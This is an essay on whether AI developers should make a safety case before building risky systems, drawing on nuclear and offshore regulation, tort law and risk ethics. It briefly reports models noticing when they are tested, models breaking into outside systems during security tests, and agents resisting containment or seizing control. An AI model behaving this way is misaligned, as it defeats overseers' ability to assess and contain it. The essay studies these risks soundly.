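# Does deliberately building a possibly dangerous AI system require a prior safety case?

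## What would it mean to require a safety case before building?

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) warn that future systems could escape human control, but continue to work towards building them. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that progress past each successive capability threshold should require a demonstration that the safeguards are sufficient. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards or a new decision become necessary. Engineers call this sort of demonstration a safety case, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must already give their regulators one.

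Requiring AI developers to make a safety case before they build a system could mean anything from having them write an internal memo to legally barring them from training a model without permission. Someone can consistently support the memo requirement and oppose the ban.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts. The objective is the condition the system must meet to count as safe enough. The argument is the reasoning for concluding that the system meets it. The evidence supports each step of that reasoning and can include test results, calculations and expert reports. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch for an imaginary AI model,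 the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The scope covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use, and the developer must write a new case once improvements to the model exceed a stated margin.

A safety case argues only that a system is "acceptably" safe because, as Kelly (2003) points out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, nobody can show that a system is absolutely safe. Whoever writes the case therefore has to compare the risk with a tolerable risk, the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator or a moral theory permits. The case also has to specify a setting, since even an ordinary house brick, Kelly's example, can't be shown to be safe without one. Kelly reports that in the safety cases he has reviewed, engineers often supply hundreds of pages of analysis without explaining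 how it bears on the objective. He calls evidence "unexplained" when it lacks an argument like this, and he considers an argument "unfounded" if no evidence supports it.

The objective of a safety case also has to concern outcomes. Many AI developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do about them. Buhl and colleagues argue that to base a safety case on its framework, a developer must not only show that it followed the framework but also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

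A simple example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company wants to run an oil and gas platform with a crew of 100. Its top claim is that, in normal production and with no more than 100 people aboard, the risk of death from fire or explosion is as low as reasonably practicable. This is the usual British test. On the leading legal interpretation, according to Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, a company must adopt an effective precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Two sub-claims support the top claim:

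- The crew will detect a gas leak and shut off the flow before it can feed a large fire. Evidence: test records for the gas detectors and shutdown valves, leak rates on similar platforms, an audit of how the crew controls maintenance work.
- If a large fire starts anyway, everyone aboard can reach a refuge and get off the platform alive. Evidence: furnace tests of the refuge walls, calculations of heat and smoke, timings from evacuation drills.

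Suppose the furnace tests show that the walls hold for 60 minutes, but the drills show that evacuation takes 90. The case fails even though each piece of evidence is sound, because together they do not support the second sub-claim. A reviewer might find the less obvious fault that an explosion that starts the fire could also breach the refuge, so one event would defeat both protections. If the company later raises the crew to 150, even a good case for the original crew would no longer cover the platform.

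### Where the method came from

Safety cases grew out of accidents. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to that fire. Safety cases were formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

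British nuclear regulators now expect a valid safety case at each stage of a plant's life. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, pays particular attention to the stage just before construction. By then the company should have done enough analysis to prove that it can operate the plant safely. An early case consists mostly of intentions, claims and principles, while a case for an operating plant needs far more detail and evidence.

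The offshore industry adopted the method after a much deadlier accident. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. The British government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to lead a public inquiry, and the energy secretary described Cullen's findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, found deficiencies and brought successful prosecutions. But Cullen criticized the inspection system for putting too little weight on auditing how Occidental managed safety, and senior managers for being too easily satisfied that all was well.

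The chief of his 106 recommendations was to make each operator responsible for assessing its own installation and presenting the result to the regulator as a safety case. The case would cover the operator's management of safety, its control of major hazards, and the crew's refuge, escape and rescue. No new installation was to start operating until the regulator had accepted its case. According to the Health and Safety Executive, which took over offshore regulation, the regulations that followed date from November 1992 and came into force on 31 May 1993.

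Barrell (1992), who headed the new offshore division, compared the duties of onshore and offshore operators in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. At the time, he explained, the owner of a hazardous plant on land only had to give the authorities certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. He thought it would be inconsistent for the state to demand a demonstration and then neither accept nor reject it.

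In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, killing the 14 servicemen aboard, after its safety case had missed the hazards that led to the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, listed failings that he considered common to safety cases in general, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints the list as a warning to its inspectors. He said that project teams routinely gave the work to outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, that the documents were too long to follow, and that the writers tried to show the aircraft was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave (2017) favoured the name "risk case" because it does not presume safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

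### Finding no danger and showing safety

An AI developer can make a mistake similar to the one in the Nimrod safety case by testing a model, finding nothing alarming and calling the model safe. Finding no danger shows that a model is safe only if there is reason to believe the tests would have found any danger that existed. In the method Buhl and colleagues describe, reviewers therefore presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The nuclear guide includes the same presumption as an adage for inspectors, and contrasts it with the attitude that a plant is safe unless someone can prove it unsafe.

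If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After a thousand trials without a failure, the system could still fail about once in every 333 uses. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take about thirty million trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Testing alone will seldom be enough for very rare and very serious harms, so the developer has to argue from an understanding of why the system behaves as it does.

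*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a developer would have to add to a clean test result. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe because the model failed a set of test tasks. The developer must also give reasons to believe that a model that fails these tasks could not cause a catastrophe, that the model failed even after extra training aimed at the tasks, and that such training reliably brings out what a model can do. It must then argue that the model will stay this weak for as long as people use it, and that the testers were roughly as inventive as those who might misuse it. Most of these premises concern how well the developer searched for dangerous capabilities.

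Feakins and colleagues think that work of this kind still starts too late, and that AI researchers rely too much on the absence of bad behaviour at release. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft engine safe to fly because of the decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Clymer and colleagues, whose premises require more than a clean test result. But it holds on one point, because none of those premises requires a developer to justify how it chose to train the model. That gap matters for a duty to make the case before building, when there is no finished model to test.

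### What counts as building an AI model

A frontier model is an AI model with general capability at or near the highest yet reached. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Reinforcement learning (RL) is later training in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model for real work, before or without a public release. Clymer and colleagues give the example of automating AI research.

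These stages do not correspond closely to the construction and operation of a platform. A new platform cannot have a fire like Piper Alpha's until oil and gas flow, so the start of operation is a natural point for a check, and Cullen placed the regulator's acceptance there. A model, by contrast, may do real work inside the company well before any customer sees it, and training can give it new abilities before then. "Before building" could therefore mean before pretraining, before a round of RL, or, read loosely, before the model is released. Most writing on AI safety cases is about the last of these. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, though they note that a developer could also use a safety case to decide whether to begin a training run.

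### A weak duty and a strong one

People who argue about safety cases tend to conflate four questions: when the case must be made, who must make it, how strong it must be, and who judges it.

The burden of proof determines who must make the case and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the offshore regime, the burden falls on the operator. Barrell stressed that a company that rejects a precaution as too costly must show that it has still done everything reasonably practicable.

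How strong the case must be depends on how much risk remains and how confident we can be in the estimate. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1%, only as an example, as an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period in which a system is in use. If that period is a year, the figure is 10,000 times the ceiling of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, although both groups are considering events that kill thousands of people. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, is a separate choice. A regulator could require near certainty that the risk is below 0.1%, or only evidence that it is more likely than not below one in ten million, and a developer might meet either requirement and fail the other.

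Hopkins considers outside scrutiny of a safety case essential and cites the Nimrod crash as proof. The Air Force approved the aircraft's safety case internally, at what it called a customer acceptance conference, and no independent regulator challenged it. But one crash cannot establish how much outside scrutiny helps, and the Nimrod safety case had other faults that a careless regulator might also have missed. Hopkins also warns that a regulator without enough expertise will merely rubber-stamp safety cases. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies test whether they are.

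Different answers to the four questions produce very different duties, and it helps to fix two of them.

| | Weak duty | Strong duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the case? | The developer | The developer |
| How strong must it be? | Strong enough for the developer's own standard | Strong enough for a standard that the developer does not control |
| Who judges it? | The developer's management | An outside body with the power to refuse |
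| When is it due? | In writing, before building starts | Before building starts, and building waits for acceptance |

Under the weak duty, a developer must write an internal justification. A poor justification does not stop the work, but a court could later use it to decide whether the developer was negligent. Under the strong duty, nobody may build until the outside body accepts the case, so doubt counts against building. OpenAI's sentence about capability thresholds fits either duty because it leaves open who judges the case. The strong duty goes further than Cullen's recommendation for new platforms, which required acceptance before operation. Its nearest precedent is the nuclear practice of justifying a plant before construction.

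Buhl and colleagues describe an arrangement between the weak and strong duties, in which developers must send their safety cases to a regulator that has no power to block anything, partly so that the regulator can learn to review them before it gains that power. An argument that developers owe the public an explanation of the risks they take would support the weak duty and perhaps this intermediate one. To support the strong duty, the argument's proponents must also show that someone outside the company is competent to judge the explanation and that the work should stop during the review.

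## Does it matter that the danger is created knowingly?

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a one in 100 chance of hitting the Earth. Governments might argue over who should pay to deflect it, but nobody has to justify its being there. Now suppose a mining company plans to tow the same asteroid into orbit around the Earth, and its own engineers put the chance of impact at one in 100. The probability and the possible death toll are the same, yet most people would think the company owes them an explanation before the tow begins.

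Two other kinds of case, unforeseen accidents and intended harm, help to classify AI. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930 had no reason to suspect that the gases would damage the ozone layer, so the damage began as an unforeseen accident. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper predicting it. Manufacturers that kept selling CFCs after that were risking a side effect they could foresee, although the gas had not changed. Intended harm differs from both, since someone who releases nerve gas on a train wants the passengers to die.

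AI developers do not want a catastrophe, but they have discussed the possibility too often to call one unforeseen. A catastrophe would most closely resemble a foreseen side effect, though a factory owner whose smoke drifts over a village foresees the harm itself, while AI developers foresee only a chance of it. Misuse complicates the comparison further, because a terrorist who designs a weapon with a model's help intends the deaths, while the developer foresaw only that somebody might try.

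The natural asteroid is a much worse match. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that the size of the risks was "something we could change with our actions". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about the popular warning that people could end up as dependent on AI as chimpanzees are on people. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces advanced AI. Carlsmith still calls building agents much more intelligent than humans "playing with fire". Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, an AI agent with the wrong objectives might work to defeat attempts to contain it.

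Some writers on AI safety nevertheless call such a catastrophe an accident. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that the word makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable and so excuses the people who took it. Several readers replied that people often blame one another for accidents. Rohin Shah mentioned the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and Steven Byrnes imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop. They are right about ordinary English. But Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defines an accident more narrowly as a bad outcome that the people in power did not want and that happened through error. A catastrophe that a developer thought fairly likely and decided to risk would fit that definition badly.

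### What developers have said they know

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The signatories accepted that the risk is serious, but did not say how large it is, whether their own models would add to it, or whether anyone should stop building.

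According to Fortune (2023), Amodei guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, and said it was "incumbent on us" to prevent that. Two years later an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He did not define "badly", so the 25% could include dictatorship or economic collapse as well as extinction. The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling outcome and suggests that he was speaking loosely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is a stronger claim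 than the one he made in that interview.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. That estimate was his own, not Anthropic's. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same month, expects humanity to lose control permanently if developers build superintelligence without better ways of making it do what they intend.

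Anthropic, as a company, tells investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Reuters described a draft in September 2026, and the document became public on 26 October. Anthropic writes that people have raised the concern "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. This wording stops short of saying that the company shares the concern. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk comes up only briefly and only in the passive voice.

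In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It also acknowledges that models may notice when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (CNA, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Anthropic admits that four of its models had already broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

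A prospectus is weaker evidence of what a company believes than it looks, because lawyers write the risk warnings partly to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Still, Anthropic admitted that a catastrophe is possible, though it gave no probability, so it would struggle to claim later that the possibility had never occurred to it.

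### From awareness to fault

American criminal law has terms for these differences. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have drawn on, sorts fault into four grades, which apply to the asteroid company as follows.

| Grade of fault | State of mind | The asteroid company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants to cause the harm | Tows the asteroid in order to destroy a city |
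| Knowledge | Is practically certain of causing the harm | Wants only the metal, but is practically certain that the asteroid will hit |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read the estimate of one in 100 and goes ahead without a good enough reason |
| Negligence | Should notice such a risk but does not | Never asks its engineers about an impact |

In everyday speech, a developer that expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and carries on is knowingly endangering people. Under the code, it does not "know" that it will cause the catastrophe, because 10% is far from practical certainty. It might be reckless, but admitting that it was aware of the risk is not enough to establish that. The risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable, and disregarding it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The commentary on the code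 gives the example of a surgeon who knows that an operation will probably kill the patient but is not reckless in performing it, because the patient has no safer option.

So whether a developer is reckless depends on whether it can justify the risk, and a safety case supplies much of that justification. The code also has an offence of recklessly endangering another person, which requires no injury, so in principle someone can be at fault for taking a risk that never causes harm. Bringing that charge against an AI developer would be new, and the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt both the size of the risk and the lack of justification.

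### How much care is enough

Civil courts usually judge dangerous conduct by whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Under his formula, the owner must take a precaution when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

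Suppose a watchman costs $5,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of losing a $400,000 barge from 2% to 0.5%. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points prevents an average loss of 0.015 × $400,000 = $6,000 a year, which is more than the watchman costs, so an owner who does without him is negligent.

The formula gives odd results when the loss is enormous. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $5 billion and each life is valued at $10 million, a round figure of the kind that American regulators use. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people, the loss is $10 billion, and the precaution is worth taking only if it cuts the probability by more than 50 percentage points. That threshold falls to one in 2,000 for a million deaths, and to one in 16 million for the deaths of all eight billion people alive. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, so for extinction the formula justifies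 almost any precaution that plausibly helps. But if the precaution is not to build the system at all, *B* includes every benefit the system would have brought, and the developer will say that this is enormous too.

Amodei accepts a duty of this general kind. In the essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI companies should answer for the harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". But a victim who sues for negligence has to identify something the developer should have done differently, and that is difficult if no developer knows how to make such a system safe. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, prefers a rule that would make developers liable even if they had been careful, just as the owner of a pet tiger must pay when it injures someone, however good the cage was.

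Lawyers call this rule strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old mine shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out a modern American version for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning those that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

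Training frontier models could meet both conditions. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". This suggests that some risk remains even with reasonable care. Very few companies train frontier models, although millions of people use chatbots. A court could still decide that the risk is too speculative to be "highly significant". Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his proposals are much more controversial than his account of the current law. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for businesses could harm the people it should protect through its effect on the cost of insurance.

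Strict liability fits awkwardly with a duty to justify in advance, because it lets a careful operator go ahead without anyone's approval as long as the operator pays for the damage. People who blast rock with dynamite can keep working under such a rule because they or their insurers usually have enough money to compensate for the damage.

### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. A company worth *A* that causes a larger loss *L* can lose only *A*. If a precaution lowers the probability of the loss by Δ*p*, society gains whenever the precaution costs less than Δ*p* × *L*, but the company gains only if it costs less than Δ*p* × *A*.

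Anthropic's listing could value the company at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Suppose a company of that size might cause a disaster that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at the value used above, and a precaution would lower the chance by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society but only $20 billion to the shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's value. If it costs $50 billion, the threat of a lawsuit will not persuade them to pay for it.

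The money that victims could collect is smaller still, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Much of an AI company's value would probably vanish after a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $132 billion at the end of June 2026. Insurance adds little. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* highlights Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

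Weil proposes making companies pay for near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $50 million of damage, and the court estimates that one in 1,000 incidents of that kind would become a $10 trillion catastrophe. The court could add punitive damages of about $10 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen. The prospect of damages it could still pay would give the developer a reason to prevent catastrophes. But the one in 1,000 estimate would be very hard to defend in court, and Weil concedes in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might learn to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he also accepts that the method would fail for any catastrophe that is unlikely to be preceded by a warning.

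These concessions matter because Weil is more optimistic about liability than most. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. But both sides accept that suing afterwards has limits for the largest harms. An op-ed in Common Dreams draws the usual conclusion, that "the only instrument that works is regulation before the fact".

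That conclusion supports some check before the harm, but the check need not be a safety case. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems. An insurer would presumably want evidence of safety before it sold the policy, so compulsory insurance could bring in something like a safety case, judged by a private company. It would not help with risks that no insurer will cover.

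Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that companies often understand their own risks better than a regulator does, which counts against having the regulator write the rules. This favours safety cases in particular, because a safety case gives that work to the company.

### Meaning no harm

Many people feel that intention makes a large moral difference, and the doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to say why. Its usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory and foresees that the blast will kill civilians nearby. The other bombs the civilians in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Even if the same number die, the doctrine permits at most the first raid. It sets four conditions:

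- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to outweigh the bad.

An AI developer who hopes to cure diseases can claim to meet the first three conditions. It does not want a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would not help it cure anything. It less clearly meets the third condition if it releases a model partly to find out what is wrong with it. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said of AI development, "I think it is an experiment", and described Anthropic as trying to put guardrails on it. If a developer learns by exposing the public to a risk, the exposure is a means, even if any resulting harm would not be.

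The fourth condition still requires the pilot who bombs the factory to show that destroying it matters enough to justify the civilian deaths. Michael Walzer added in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that the pilot must also try to reduce those deaths, even at some risk to himself. Philosophers who reject double effect think that intention makes no difference to whether an act is permissible, but they too think that harm that is only foreseen needs a justification.

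Foresight can create a duty to justify because a person who foresees a harm can compare it with the expected benefit, look for a safer way or decide not to act. The chemists of 1930 could do none of this for the ozone layer. The people at risk can't make that choice themselves, so they can fairly expect reasons from whoever makes it for them. It is harder to say whether they must also consent. Foresight alone supports the weak duty, but not the strong duty to wait for outside acceptance.

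### Doubtful forecasts and silent companies

A developer can be reckless even if it is trying to do good and takes the danger seriously, as its warnings may show. Good intentions rule out the highest grade of fault, but recklessness has never required ill will, and the expected benefits already count in deciding whether the risk is justifiable. The surgeon's defence succeeds because of the patient's chances, and it would fail if it rested only on her good intentions.

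The objection that a contested forecast is not knowledge is harder to answer. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, called the estimate "highly-unstable", and had raised it above 10% by May 2022. Axios reports that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A sincere forecast can also be wrong, and a negligible risk does not become substantial because a developer believes it is.

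But uncertainty about a risk is different from ignorance of it. Chemical companies disputed Molina and Rowland's prediction for years, but unlike the chemists of 1930, they knew about the possible danger. This is a favorable example for forecasters, because the prediction came true and many warnings do not. A developer that thinks the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere between 0.1% and 20% has no basis for treating it as zero. If the developer now believes its earlier estimates were too high, it can explain why, and that explanation would be part of a safety case.

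The most practical objection is that a duty triggered by admissions would punish candour. If Anthropic had to justify its models because Amodei and Hubinger spoke frankly, its rivals would learn to keep quiet, and the signatories of 2023 would face a duty that Meta, whose leaders had not signed, would avoid. Researchers might also stop looking for dangers that their employers would have to acknowledge. This seems to be a sound argument against making the duty depend on what a company says.

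The duty can depend instead on what a developer ought to know, as liability for negligence already does. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have brought them the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. Similarly, a developer that trains a model as capable as its rivals' could not plead ignorance of what those rivals have published, including Anthropic's account of its models breaking into real systems. Nor could it avoid the duty by skipping tests that a reasonable developer would have run.

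After a disaster, it is easy to misjudge what a company should have known, because the warnings that mattered stand out from the rest. A court would have to work out what was reasonable at the time, possibly years later and from whatever records the company had kept. Under the weak duty, those records would at least include a justification made before building started.

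## How much risk may be imposed on everyone without their consent?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to release the model GPT-5.

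Häggström acknowledges that the cases differ in three ways. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman has not asked for permission. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint, but only the last clearly does. The unknown risk could be far below 1% or far above it. The stakes are larger on both sides, because a useful AI model could do much more good than saving a family five minutes. If the taxi were taking a patient to hospital and the delay carried a 5% chance of killing her, she and her family might well tell the driver to jump. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, but that is weak evidence that the risk was low, because even a 1% risk of disaster would leave a 99% chance of avoiding one.

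Nothing is entirely safe, so Häggström would not object to a chance of extinction of one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. If only survival counts, AI would have to lower the chance of extinction from other causes by more than two percentage points to justify a 2% risk. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges, without a calculation, to be a double-digit percentage.

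He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about one chance in 1,700. In reality, the releases would not be independent, because one model's good behavior is some evidence that a similar model will behave well. Even so, a limit on the risk of extinction has to cover all developers' models combined, but each company's safety case covers only its own.

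### Why driving makes consent difficult

Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of dying. If people had a right to refuse every such increase, a single objector could stop all traffic. But if consent never mattered, a factory could expose a village to a deadly gas whenever its customers gained more than the villagers could expect to lose. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that most people would forbid a driver to take a one in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but would allow a chance of one in a billion. It is difficult to explain where the line between them falls.

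The philosopher Robert Nozick thought this question especially hard for people who believe in strong individual rights. In their view, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a harm is not excused because it is small. Sven Ove Hansson, who recounts the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that a right against risk must have exceptions, and that theories of rights do not provide them.

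Medicine has a stricter rule, informed consent, under which each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström doubts that this rule can govern large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, such projects would stop, and according to Hansson, anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent. Philosophers have therefore looked for conditions that could make a risk fair even if some people exposed to it never agreed.

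### Paying for the risk

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick considered permitting risky acts if the risk-taker pays compensation, either to everyone who faces the risk or only to those harmed. He did not think compensation was always enough, because people would fear some harms even if they knew they would be compensated.

A developer could not compensate victims after an extinction, because no one would be left to receive the money, but it could pay everyone in advance. If each life is worth $10 million, the round figure used earlier for American regulators, each person would be owed $1,000 for a one in 10,000 chance of death. Paying eight billion people would cost $8 trillion, four times the value that Anthropic's stock market listing might give the company. Even that is probably too little, because regulators base such figures on what people accept for small risks to themselves,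 and someone who would accept $1,000 for such a risk might want much more if her children would die with her. Paying people also does not obtain their consent if they have no chance to refuse.

Hansson's own proposal is to permit a risk if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. People can exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, so a risk from AI could qualify even though most people cannot endanger its developer in return. A developer could argue that new medicines and cheaper goods will compensate everyone for the risk.

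But the developer would have to show that the benefits reach the people who bear the risk. A subsistence farmer who never uses AI would lose as much as a shareholder in San Francisco if humanity went extinct, and at present can expect to gain far less. Hansson's test requires a developer to explain what each group gets in return, which few risk assessments attempt, but it does not set a maximum probability.

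### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism, a theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the complaints of individuals instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. When an act is risky, they disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known.

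Suppose a disease will leave a million children unable to walk, and a vaccine would prevent this but kill one of them, though nobody can tell which. Before the vaccinations, every child has good reason to want the vaccine, because being able to walk is worth a one in a million chance of death. Afterwards, one child is dead, and her complaint is stronger than the complaint any of the others would have had about being unable to walk. In *Contractualism and social risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2015) defends *ex ante* contractualism, the view that we should judge the vaccine by the reasons each child has beforehand. Judging it by the complaints people have afterwards is called *ex post* contractualism.

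Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint is about a one in 10,000 chance of her own death, close to an average American's annual chance of dying on the roads. If the system offers her enough in return, her complaint is weak. Everyone else's deaths would not strengthen it, so in its simplest form the theory leaves out what most people find worst about extinction. The *ex post* view can forbid too much. If the catastrophe happened, everyone would have an overwhelming complaint, but a theorist who gave that complaint its full weight, however improbable the catastrophe, would have to forbid driving as well.

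*Ex ante* contractualists cannot easily rely on compensation either. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that their theory fails to explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third version, which discounts a complaint by the objective chance of harm, not by how likely the harm seems to the people deciding. The difference could matter a great deal for AI, because whether a trained model would try to seize control may depend largely on facts about the model that are already fixed. A developer who estimates the risk at 10% may not know whether the true chance is close to zero or close to one. On this version, people could have a very strong complaint against a release that seemed only moderately risky, and the developer could find this out only by studying the model.

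### Counting expected deaths

Expected-value reasoning does take numbers into account. Like Learned Hand's formula, it multiplies a probability by a loss, here the number of deaths. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800,000 expected deaths:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000

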